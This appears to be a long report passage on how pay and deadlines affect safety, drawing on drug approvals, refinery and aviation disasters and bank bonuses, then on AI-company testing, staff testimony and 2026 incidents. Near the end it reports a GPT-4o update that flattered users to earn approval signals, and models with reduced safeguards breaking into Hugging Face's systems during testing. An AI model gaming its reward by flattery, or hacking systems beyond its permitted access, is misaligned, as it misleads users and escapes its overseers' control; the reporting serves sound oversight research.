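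Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The lower figure comes from multiplying 77 December approvals a year in the United States and Europe by about 1,200 reports of suspected harm per drug, a 20% excess in reports, and the 7.6% of reports that involve a death. The estimate is rough at best, because the drug may not have caused the harm reported and many of the patients were already seriously ill. It also omits everyone who benefited from getting a drug sooner. If regulators are usually too cautious, rushed December approvals could do more good than harm, although it would be odd to relax standards only at the end of the year.

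This study is in some ways more relevant to AI companies than the ones about official deadlines, because a company that abolishes its launch bonus will still have quarter-ends, holidays and announced dates. The paper proposes two remedies that a company could copy. One is a limit on approvals in any month, such as twice the average of the previous 11 months. The other is a "holding tank", in which anything approved during a rush is reviewed again once the rush is over. An AI company could release a model finished in the last week of a quarter to a small group of users, and to everyone else only after a second team had read the test results.

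### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and caught fire. BP set up a panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

The panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and burns, from process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials under control. BP had emphasised personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rates. Izundu reported that the panel concluded BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence that its processes were safe. The refinery's bonus plan also measured safety by injuries, which counted for about a tenth of the payout, while cutting costs counted for about half.

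Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of explosions because the two have different causes. Gloves, handrails and careful driving prevent most injuries, while explosions result from worn-out pipes, broken gauges and procedures that people have stopped following. Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a one in 500 annual chance of a disaster. Its managers fund a campaign against falls by postponing repairs. The campaign halves the injuries, but the postponed repairs raise the chance of a disaster to one in 50. A disaster is now ten times as likely, yet the site will probably go years without one, and its injury record will look better than before.

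The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) warned that time without an accident can breed complacency, because people forget what the safeguards are for and "forget to be afraid". Regulators can make the same mistake. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, an investigator at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticized the federal workplace safety agency for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates and for carrying out only one planned inspection of process safety at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents. The board also found failings at every level of BP and called for new indicators of safety performance.

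BP accepted that it had to change but, as Pitcher reported, strongly disagreed with many of the board's findings. Investigations like these are detailed and usually well informed, but they start from a disaster. Other refineries may have paid managers in the same way and never exploded. The Texas City case shows how a company can misread its own safety record, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much the bonus plan added to the danger.

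An AI company could make BP's mistake by paying staff to reduce rude answers, false statements or complaints from users. These problems are common, easy to count and worth reducing. But a polite and accurate model could still help someone make a biological weapon, and the time staff spend improving its everyday answers may leave less for the tests that would reveal this.

### Rewards for reporting nothing

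A bonus for few injuries can also lead staff to report fewer of them without making anybody safer. If each member of a 20-person crew loses a $500 bonus when anyone reports an injury, a worker who goes to the nurse with a sprained wrist costs the other 19 a total of $9,500. Many workers would keep quiet about the injury, and so would some supervisors.

In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, estimated from a survey that about 22% of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low rates of reported injuries. Others rewarded behaviour such as attending training or pointing out hazards. Experts and industry officials told the office that rewards for low rates could discourage workers from reporting injuries, and that rewards for good behaviour were less likely to do so.

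The direct evidence was weaker than the experts' confidence suggests. The office found only six suitable studies of safety incentive schemes. Two of them tested for an effect on reporting, and neither found any. These results don't prove the experts wrong, because under-reporting is hard to study when an unreported injury usually leaves no record. A stronger study would compare the company's figures with a source that its managers don't control, such as hospital records. At an AI company, an outside team could provide that comparison by checking a random sample of logs for incidents that staff failed to report.

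### Transocean's best year

In its first proxy statement after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, Transocean announced that, by its own measures, 2010 had been the best year for safety in its history. The company owned the drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. The explosion killed eleven people, nine of them Transocean employees, and the well leaked oil for almost three months.

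The statement was accurate in a narrow sense. Safety counted for a quarter of executives' annual bonus, and the company judged it by the rate of recordable incidents and by a score for how severe they could have been. Fewer injuries elsewhere in its worldwide fleet more than made up for the disaster. After a public outcry, the executives gave the safety part of their bonuses, more than $250,000, to a fund for the victims' families.

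The year before, Transocean had withheld executives' bonuses altogether after four workers died in separate accidents. This showed that the board would overrule the formula, and gave executives good reason to fear another bad year. The penalty didn't prevent the explosion, which also involved decisions by BP and other contractors. We can't tell from one case whether the penalty was useless or just too small, too late or aimed at the wrong people. But a company can easily correct the design fault by stipulating that a single catastrophe reduces the safety score to zero, whatever happened at its other sites.

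Andrew Hopkins and Sarah Maslen studied bonus schemes in hazardous industries for their book *Risky Rewards* (2015). They argued that companies at risk of major accidents should base safety bonuses on warning signs of those accidents, such as leaks, instead of on injuries. They said even a small bonus can direct managers' attention to these signs. They also criticised long-term share awards, which are often much larger than the annual bonus and depend on returns to shareholders.

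Warning signs are far more common than disasters, so a company can learn from them within a year. But they are easy to hide, and a manager paid a bonus for having few leaks has the same reason not to report them as a crew paid a bonus for having few injuries. Hopkins has therefore long favoured rewarding good reports of trouble. An AI company could do the same by paying staff for well-documented near misses, such as when an agent gets past one safeguard and another stops it.

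The oil industry adopted better measures after Texas City. The American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, published a standard in 2010 that ranks events from serious releases of dangerous material down to weaknesses in routine maintenance. By April 2025, companies and public bodies had dealt with 25 of the 26 recommendations the Chemical Safety Board made after the explosion, according to AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025). Most of that progress came through rules, standards and engineering.

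### Boeing's larger share for safety

Boeing gave safety much more weight in bonuses than Transocean or Microsoft did. In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers at the factory had not put back four bolts. Until then, financial results had determined 75% of the annual bonus in Boeing's commercial aircraft division, and operational goals, including safety and quality, had determined the rest. For 2024, Boeing based 60% of that bonus on safety and quality. In its defence and services divisions, financial results still determined 75%, but safety and quality now determined all of the remaining 25%.

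With 60% of the bonus at stake, an employee can lose more by ignoring a fault than by missing a financial target, if the fault affects the score. The plan also covered ordinary staff, including those who do the assembly work. However, one inspector who finds an extra defect in a division of 50,000 people will hardly change the division's score, so the new weights probably mattered more as a message about priorities than as a financial incentive.

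Production has since recovered. After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 a month. In October 2025 it raised the limit to 42 because it was satisfied enough with Boeing's manufacturing. The bonus plan deserves little of the credit. The regulator had put more inspectors in the factories and used the limit as leverage. Boeing also got a new chief executive, lost weeks of production to a strike in 2024 and began buying back the supplier that made the fuselages. The limit was a much stronger incentive than any bonus, because Boeing could not sell more aircraft until it convinced an outside regulator that it was building them properly.

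### Social goals in executives' pay

A single company changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of pay, so some researchers compare hundreds of companies. Caroline Flammer, Bryan Hong and Dylan Minor (2019) studied large American companies that began to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals, which can include employee safety. After adopting such goals, companies reduced their emissions, filed more green technology patents and rose in value compared with companies that hadn't adopted them.

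Shira Cohen, Igor Kadach, Gaizka Ormazabal and Stefan Reichelstein (2023) found that the share of listed companies in their international sample that tied executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals rose from about 1% in 2011 to 38% in 2021. Environmental and social performance improved after companies adopted these goals, but financial performance did not. This weakens the argument that the goals pay for themselves, though not the case for using them to protect people outside the company.

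Neither study assigned the goals at random. A board that has just decided to cut emissions may rewrite the pay plan and order cleaner equipment in the same month, and emissions would then fall even if no executive cared about the bonus. Comparing a company with its own past accounts for permanent differences between companies, but not for a change in priorities that coincides with the new plan. Cohen and her coauthors also found that adoption was associated with pressure from large investors, which could have caused the improvement without the pay plan.

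Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita (2022) raised a more basic objection after examining pay at the hundred or so largest American companies, about half of which used such goals. The goals usually covered a few aspects of the welfare of a few groups. Because of the multitask problem, executives may serve those groups at the expense of others whose interests matter as much but aren't in the plan. Bebchuk and Tallarita also found that companies almost never published enough for outsiders to judge whether executives had earned the money. Companies can then use a vague goal to raise executives' pay, which could happen with a security score like Microsoft's.

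For AI, their second objection, about secrecy, is stronger than their first, about narrow measures. Severe misuse of a model is in one sense a narrow concern, but it could affect more people than almost anything else in a bonus plan, so a board that measures it well has less reason to worry about neglecting other groups. Secrecy is harder to excuse because a company can usually publish the measure's weight, target and score without revealing how to attack its model.

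Emissions are also a much easier target than a model's safety, because factory operators can measure emissions every day and know many ways to reduce them. The studies therefore suggest that tying executives' pay to a target can help where a company has a reliable measure and a known remedy, both of which red teaming lacks.

### Loan officers and bankers' bonuses

In 2005, a large American bank tested volume pay by switching some of its small-business loan officers to pay based partly on the loans they made and leaving others on fixed salaries. Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David analysed the records and found that the first group approved more and larger loans, and that defaults rose by roughly a quarter. Both groups worked for the same bank in the same economy, which rules out many other explanations. The result matches that of the experiment with Indian loan officers, but here the lending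 was real and the officers' careers were at stake.

The bank had presumably hoped that its officers would find more good customers. They brought in more applications, but they also became less strict in judging the ones they had. An AI company that pays product managers for finding new uses for a model should expect some of them to judge those uses more leniently, unless someone else makes the decision.

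After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tried to solve this problem among senior bankers by making banks defer their bonuses. If things went wrong, banks could reduce or cancel a bonus before paying it (malus) or recover it afterwards (clawback). Britain adopted some of the strictest rules. Its most senior bankers could wait up to eight years for part of a bonus, and banks had to be able to recover the money for at least seven years after awarding it.

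A board with the power to take back pay may not use it until outsiders force it to, as happened at the American bank Wells Fargo. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank had been dismissing junior staff over fake accounts for years, but it acted on the pay of its chief executive, John Stumpf, only after regulators had fined it and Congress had summoned him. Stumpf gave up $41 million in unearned shares in September 2016, and the board recovered a further $28 million the following April.

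Britain has recently loosened its rules. In 2023, it abolished the limit on bonuses, which had been twice a banker's salary. In October 2025, regulators cut the deferral period for senior bankers to four years and let banks pay out part of the money sooner. They wanted to make London more attractive to banks and bring its rules closer to those of rival financial centres. Abolishing the limit can reasonably be defended even on safety grounds, because banks had responded to it by raising salaries, which they can't cut after a disaster. Shorter deferral is harder to defend on those grounds.

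Nobody has established how many bad loans long deferral of pay prevented. Britain introduced it along with higher capital requirements, tougher supervision and personal liability for senior managers, so a calmer decade in banking doesn't show which measure worked. Now that Britain has loosened its deferral rules, researchers may eventually get better evidence if they can compare British banks with those in countries that kept theirs, but loans made under the new rules will take years to go bad.

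Drug safety gives an idea of how long deferral might have to last. In the study by Downing and colleagues, half of the products with safety events had their first one more than 4.2 years after approval. A four-year deferral would have ended before those events. AI companies can see misuse of a popular chatbot within days, but a model's contribution to a weapon or a long-running fraud might take as long to emerge as a drug's side effects.

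### What carries over to AI companies

People at AI companies, like people in all these industries, see output and cost immediately but learn about harm late, if at all. The evidence that people hurry before a deadline and the lesson of Texas City therefore probably apply to them too.

An American drug can't go on sale until the FDA approves it, and Boeing can't raise production without permission. In both cases, a company that cuts corners risks being refused by a regulator that doesn't share its profits. American AI developers can release a model without a licence, so a bonus plan or an internal release gate would have to prevent unsafe releases on its own, which it has never had to do in these industries. The drug studies suggest that even a regulator can come under the same pressure as the companies it oversees if its budget depends on speed.

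AI also lacks long records. Carpenter and his critics could argue about individual warnings because the FDA publishes the date of every approval and every change to a label. AI developers have only recently had to report serious incidents to some American states. They don't publish planned launch dates, so outsiders can't tell whether a company hurried a launch or had finished early.

Records are more useful when the technology changes slowly. A drug remains the same molecule for decades. A refinery's pipes corrode in familiar ways, and experience with one unit helps engineers judge the next. AI developers replace or modify their models within months, so an incident record may describe a system that hardly anyone still uses. This is a reason to prefer measures that stay meaningful across models, such as how long a serious finding remains open, to counts of particular failures.

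Another obstacle is the small number of AI launches. If launches made just before a deadline led to serious problems 15% of the time and other launches 5% of the time, as in Carpenter's corrected figures, researchers would need about 140 launches of each kind for a good chance of detecting the difference. At 40 major launches a year across the industry, split evenly between the two kinds, that would take seven years. If companies recorded when each test began and ended, researchers could find out much sooner whether testing shrinks as the announced date approaches, perhaps from a few dozen launches.

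## What employees at AI companies report

Employees of AI companies know which launch dates their managers were aiming for, which tests their team dropped to meet those dates, and who got promoted afterwards. Researchers have interviewed technology workers about such pressures since at least 2019, and in 2026 several people left leading AI developers and publicly explained why.

### Responsible AI work before ChatGPT

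The early interviews were mostly with people who worked on "responsible AI", which means looking for unfair or otherwise harmful results in products that use machine learning. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 such workers at 19 organisations in late 2019. They found some of them through earlier interviewees' recommendations and asked directly about performance reviews and incentives.

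Eleven of the 26 did this work in their own time, outside their official jobs. One said volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance evaluations. Companies most commonly judged interviewees on work that brought in revenue, so people on product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or lost customers. Some argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. Others asked in meetings what would happen if investigative journalists found out. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in models being prepared for launch.

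This is roughly what the multitask model predicts, though the volunteers don't fit its simplest version, in which people stop doing unrewarded work entirely. But a study that recruits people who still do the work will miss everyone who gave it up.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports similar complaints from 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms. Product managers decided whether there was time for an ethics review. A former employee whom the study calls Sam said colleagues liked her suggestions but told her they had to get to launch. Teams often asked for advice only after they had trained the model, when acting on it would cause a delay. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because the team could then change direction without missing a deadline.

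Ethics staff also had to meet a high standard of proof. James, an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged, had to look for evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong. Dave, who worked on user safety, had been told early on that making an ethics measure one of the chief executive's main targets would change everything. But when ethics staff offered engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no good answer. A weighted metric would have the same problem.

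Some of the obstacles had little to do with pay. Reorganisations gave James three bosses in a three-month internship, and they broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on to get anything done. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

Slowing a product down carried a personal risk. Sam said it was risky to be very loud about wanting more caution. Dave had started the ethics work at one company, but he left because he expected that he would have to tell a team to cancel a launch, without the seniority or protection to do so safely. Many interviewees thought these pressures were worse for people from marginalised groups.

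A written procedure can make an objection less personal. It is easier for a junior engineer to point out that a checklist item is unfinished than to tell a manager that the launch should wait. Madaio, Stark and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners on a fairness checklist for *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. According to the abstract, they concluded that checklists could turn improvised processes into formal ones and give individual advocates more power, but that a company's culture may affect whether checklists work. Ali's interviewees didn't expect a checklist to change a product by itself, but thought it could bring in expert reviewers who might.

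Interviews like these are good evidence of how pressure reaches people and what they believe their company rewards. Those beliefs affect behavior even when they are wrong. Engineers who think a delay will hurt their chances of promotion will avoid delays, even if the promotion panel might have given them credit for one. A company that starts rewarding justified delays therefore has to convince its staff that it really will, perhaps by promoting someone who asked for a delay.

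However, these studies predate the race to release chatbots, and they mostly concerned fairness in the products of large companies. A model that can hack into other companies may cause similar arguments about launch dates to a biased recommendation system, but it is far more likely to get the chief executive's attention.

### Recent studies of red teamers

Newer research deals more closely with pre-release testing, but hardly any of it is about the leading developers. *Organization Matters* (2025) used the same interview questions for red teamers in industry and at universities, including one contractor hired by a technology company. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on 22 interviews, several of them with students. The researchers based their questions on datasets and articles that the interviewees had published, to keep them from describing an idealised version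 of their work. This makes the answers more reliable, but it favours people whose employers let them publish. According to the study, companies often do their red teaming in confidential settings, which limits what outsiders can observe.

AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has designed a survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coventry University's ethics board has approved it. The questions cover what concerns employees could raise, what stops them, and how their company evaluates concerns. Respondents don't have to name their employer. The survey also includes questions about trivial details that only insiders should know, to keep out impostors without identifying anyone.

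AIWI plans to publish a report on the results. The survey should reveal more about obstacles to speaking up than about pay, which isn't among its listed topics. AIWI also says it won't compare companies, so the report won't show whether staff feel freer to object at companies that reward safety work, though this may reassure respondents who worry about making their employer look bad.

### Resignations in 2026

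The most relevant public testimony comes from David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026 and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in early October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He probably had a better view than most people outside senior management of how testing and launch dates affected each other.

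Robinson wrote that as OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next, it is "failing to achieve the level of care ...". He objected to its habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge, and wanted protections more like those in nuclear power and aviation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed to fight for fundamental change, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. He decided to push for change from outside instead.

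OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Mint also reports that the company is working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The reply and the criticism can both be true, because OpenAI could pause some work when a test reveals an extreme danger, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, and still leave too little time for ordinary testing before other launches.

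Robinson blamed the company's culture. Mint quotes him describing a safety approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they come up, among people who have succeeded through extreme confidence. If he is right, a safety bonus might do little. A manager who has $50,000 of deferred pay at stake, but believes that rushing adds only 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an incident, would expect to lose $50 by rushing, not the $2,500 in the earlier example. A release gate would still stop this manager because it doesn't depend on the manager's beliefs.

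Two researchers who resigned in February were less specific about testing. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to show advertisements in ChatGPT, arguing that the business it was building had "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026). She was writing about revenue and users' privacy, but a safety framework is also a set of rules that may be expensive to follow. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let the company's values govern its actions. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. His letter is evidence of dissatisfaction at a company known for caution, but we can't tell from it whether pay, competition or something else was responsible.

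### Reasons to stay

In September 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and motivations of AI systems, published video interviews with 12 people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They spoke mainly about the danger of superintelligent AI, but several also explained why they had stayed or left. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the risk of human extinction at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced that risk. Jeffrey Ladish, the only interviewee from Anthropic, left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

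Nanda's answer shows that some well-informed people consider safety work at these companies worth doing. But he was judging his own work, and he could think it worthwhile even if he thought his employer did too little overall. People who stay also have a reason to think well of the company. In Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, advises viewers to be suspicious of what she says because the lab pays her.

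Competition gives staff another reason to stay. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the writer Jasmine Sun described a widespread belief in the industry that somebody will build superintelligence regardless of what any one person or company does. An employee who believes this may keep quiet about a rushed test even without a financial motive, because a delay would seem only to help a less careful rival. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disagrees. According to SMARTmania, he thinks that companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem, and that they could stop on their own.

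Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees aren't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to take part, and members of safety teams are over-represented. It has filmed 22 interviews and published 12 so far. Palisade broadly agrees with Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who resigned in early September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. An organisation with the opposite view could probably have found 12 employees proud of their company's testing.

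### Who speaks and who keeps quiet

Confidentiality limits what even people who agree to be interviewed can say. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four who took part refused to be recorded. The people under the strictest agreements may well know the most about launch decisions.

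Equity also gives employees a reason to stay silent. Until the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later took part in Palisade's series, refused to sign, although his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then abandoned the practice, but staff who speak out while still employed can lose their jobs, along with any shares they haven't yet earned.

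Employees who are sure of keeping their jobs may still hold back a warning because it could cost their colleagues money. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that a launch, or a rise in the company's value, can act as a collective reward and lead staff to censor themselves when outside reviewers ask questions. For example, if 2,000 employees each hold $1 million in shares, a warning that causes a delay and lowers the company's value by 1% would cost them a total of $20 million on paper. The paper's suggested remedies include anonymous surveys, private interviews, a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover, and bonuses for compliance.

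Outsiders can't tell from the number of people who make a complaint how many share it. If six of a company's 1,000 employees resign and say that launches crowd out testing, perhaps 100 employees think so and 6% of them spoke up, or perhaps 600 think so and 1% did. An absence of resignations doesn't prove that employees are satisfied either. Jan Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for "quite some time" before reaching a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

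A random sample would be far more informative. If a trusted outsider questioned 200 randomly chosen employees and all of them answered, the result would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. In practice, many wouldn't answer. A recent AI Impacts survey of opinions on AI risk got 1,489 responses, from only about a tenth of the people contacted.

The questions should be about specific events, such as whether the respondent's team dropped a planned test before the last launch and what the manager praised in the latest review. The answers could show whether teams with different rewards drop tests at different rates. Even if everyone answered honestly, the answers wouldn't show whether different pay would have changed a launch, because nobody can observe the same launch under two bonus plans.

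### Staff pressure on management

Employees also create incentives for their leaders. The best AI researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, and an executive who upsets them may lose them to a rival. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) quotes an OpenAI investor who thinks AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people.

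Suppose a company would earn an extra $60 million by launching without a final round of tests, but two leading researchers would resign in protest and cost $40 million each to replace. Skipping the tests would then lose the company $20 million. If the two people objecting were instead red teamers who cost $1 million each to replace, the company would gain $58 million by ignoring them. The threat of leaving is therefore strongest when the researchers who build the models support the testers.

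Companies also find it harder to punish employees who act together. In July 2026, employees of several developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. Of the 1,134 signatures on 28 July, 533 came from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed publicly, but 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, remained anonymous. Some of them may have worked for companies whose leaders hadn't signed, or wanted privacy for other reasons, but so many anonymous signatures still suggest that many employees saw some risk in making even a fairly respectable request.

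Curi describes several occasions when staff may have changed what a company did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI says it has a lot of internal debate but its policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology. Curi's sources add that executives were also responding to safety incidents and a political backlash.

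Wiblin is more confident. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that staff objections and outside criticism have together achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and partly because the companies fear losing talent. He is campaigning for more such pressure, so he has reason to emphasise its successes.

Curi's examples all concern politics, regulation or government contracts. In none of them did staff win more time to test a model before its launch. Researchers can criticise a political donation without revealing secrets because it is public, but to protest about an unfinished test they might have to disclose confidential information. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the trust needed to keep its systems safe. Curi saw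 this as a sign of how much dissent the company would tolerate. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who know about a rushed test may now be more careful about whom they tell.

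## Whether release behaviour has changed

Outsiders can see when a company released a model and whether a safety report came with it, but they can rarely check an employee's account of a rushed test. If rewards for safety work affect what companies do, companies should eventually delay, restrict or cancel some launches because of what their testers found. In most of the best-known cases from 2024 and 2025, companies tested less or reported late, but in several cases from 2026 they held models back.

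### Short tests and late reports

In May 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o in about a week. The Washington Post reported two months later that safety staff had felt pressure to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. It announced the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, so even a two-day delay would have let Google go first.

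The Financial Times reported a similar cut in testing time at OpenAI in April 2025. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but by 2025 were given days, sometimes less than a week. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and that the tests had become less thorough. Many outlets repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they all relied on the Financial Times article.

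The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the change. OpenAI had described those six months as time spent making the model safer, which includes retraining as well as testing. It also told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the work faster. However, someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A one-week test would miss such a capability unless testers had become many times faster at finding it.

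Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report for the model about three weeks later. It called the early version experimental but opened it to all users of its chatbot within days. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a report, and safety researchers at rival companies publicly criticised xAI for it. An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it didn't publish a report until six weeks after the launch.

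The companies that released models without a safety report evidently didn't treat publishing one as a condition of launch. Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report* goes too far in calling such releases an industry-wide collapse of transparency, because a company can finish its tests and still write them up late. Staff who are rewarded for the launch but not for the report would behave this way, but so would a small, overworked team without that incentive.

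### The update that flattered users

The best-documented mistake of 2025 was an update to GPT-4o that looked good in OpenAI's usual checks but made the model sycophantic. OpenAI began rolling it out on 24 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

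In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and engineers adjust the model towards answers that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

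Before launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) but used them more to track progress than to stop launches, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off, though nobody explicitly named sycophancy as the problem.

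OpenAI launched the new version despite the unease of a few testers because users in the trial had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up clicks, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A model that has learned to please users will do well in a trial that measures whether users are pleased. In Baker's terms, OpenAI trained and approved the model using a measure that was misaligned with the goal.

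Afterwards, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, hallucination, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence is indirect or subjective and the user trial looks good. It also started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. In April, good scores had outweighed the testers' unease, as can happen under a weighted metric. The new rule is closer to a release gate, though someone still has to decide how much unease is enough to block a launch. A public failure prompted the change, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention bonuses or performance reviews, either as a cause of the mistake or as part of the remedy.

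### A breach before any release

All these cases concern models that reached the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's models did serious damage during testing when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI hadn't released. They got in through a malicious dataset that exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed data, and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model.

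OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Testers often do this to learn the most a model can do, but it made the models more dangerous in testing than they would have been after release. OpenAI later concluded that its public safeguards at the time would have prevented the breach. A release gate couldn't have stopped a breach that happened during testing, and a bonus for finishing planned tests would have rewarded the team for running this one on schedule. A company that ties pay to testing therefore also has to reward keeping the tests contained.

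Other developers had similar failures. Techlusive's *Why OpenAI paused work on Astra AI model after internal cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models breached three companies during testing and that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI disclosed comparable incidents.

Proposed rules could miss this kind of event. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require companies to report incidents only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill was drafted before the breach became public, which may explain the gap.

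### How long OpenAI delayed Astra

OpenAI slowed down twice that summer. After the breach, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured their training systems. On 7 August, it partially paused GPT-6 Astra over the model's possible Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over hacking risks. The breach best explains the first pause and the Critical threshold best explains the second, although OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons for the overall slowdown.

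Politics may also have played a part. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian report based on The Guardian's, notes that OpenAI announced the slowdown on 18 August, a week after Senator Bernie Sanders sent a letter demanding that AI companies pause. The letter can't explain the restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI had already announced on 7 August, but it could have influenced how much OpenAI said in public about the rest.

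OpenAI reported that the slowdown was very expensive and delayed its research. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

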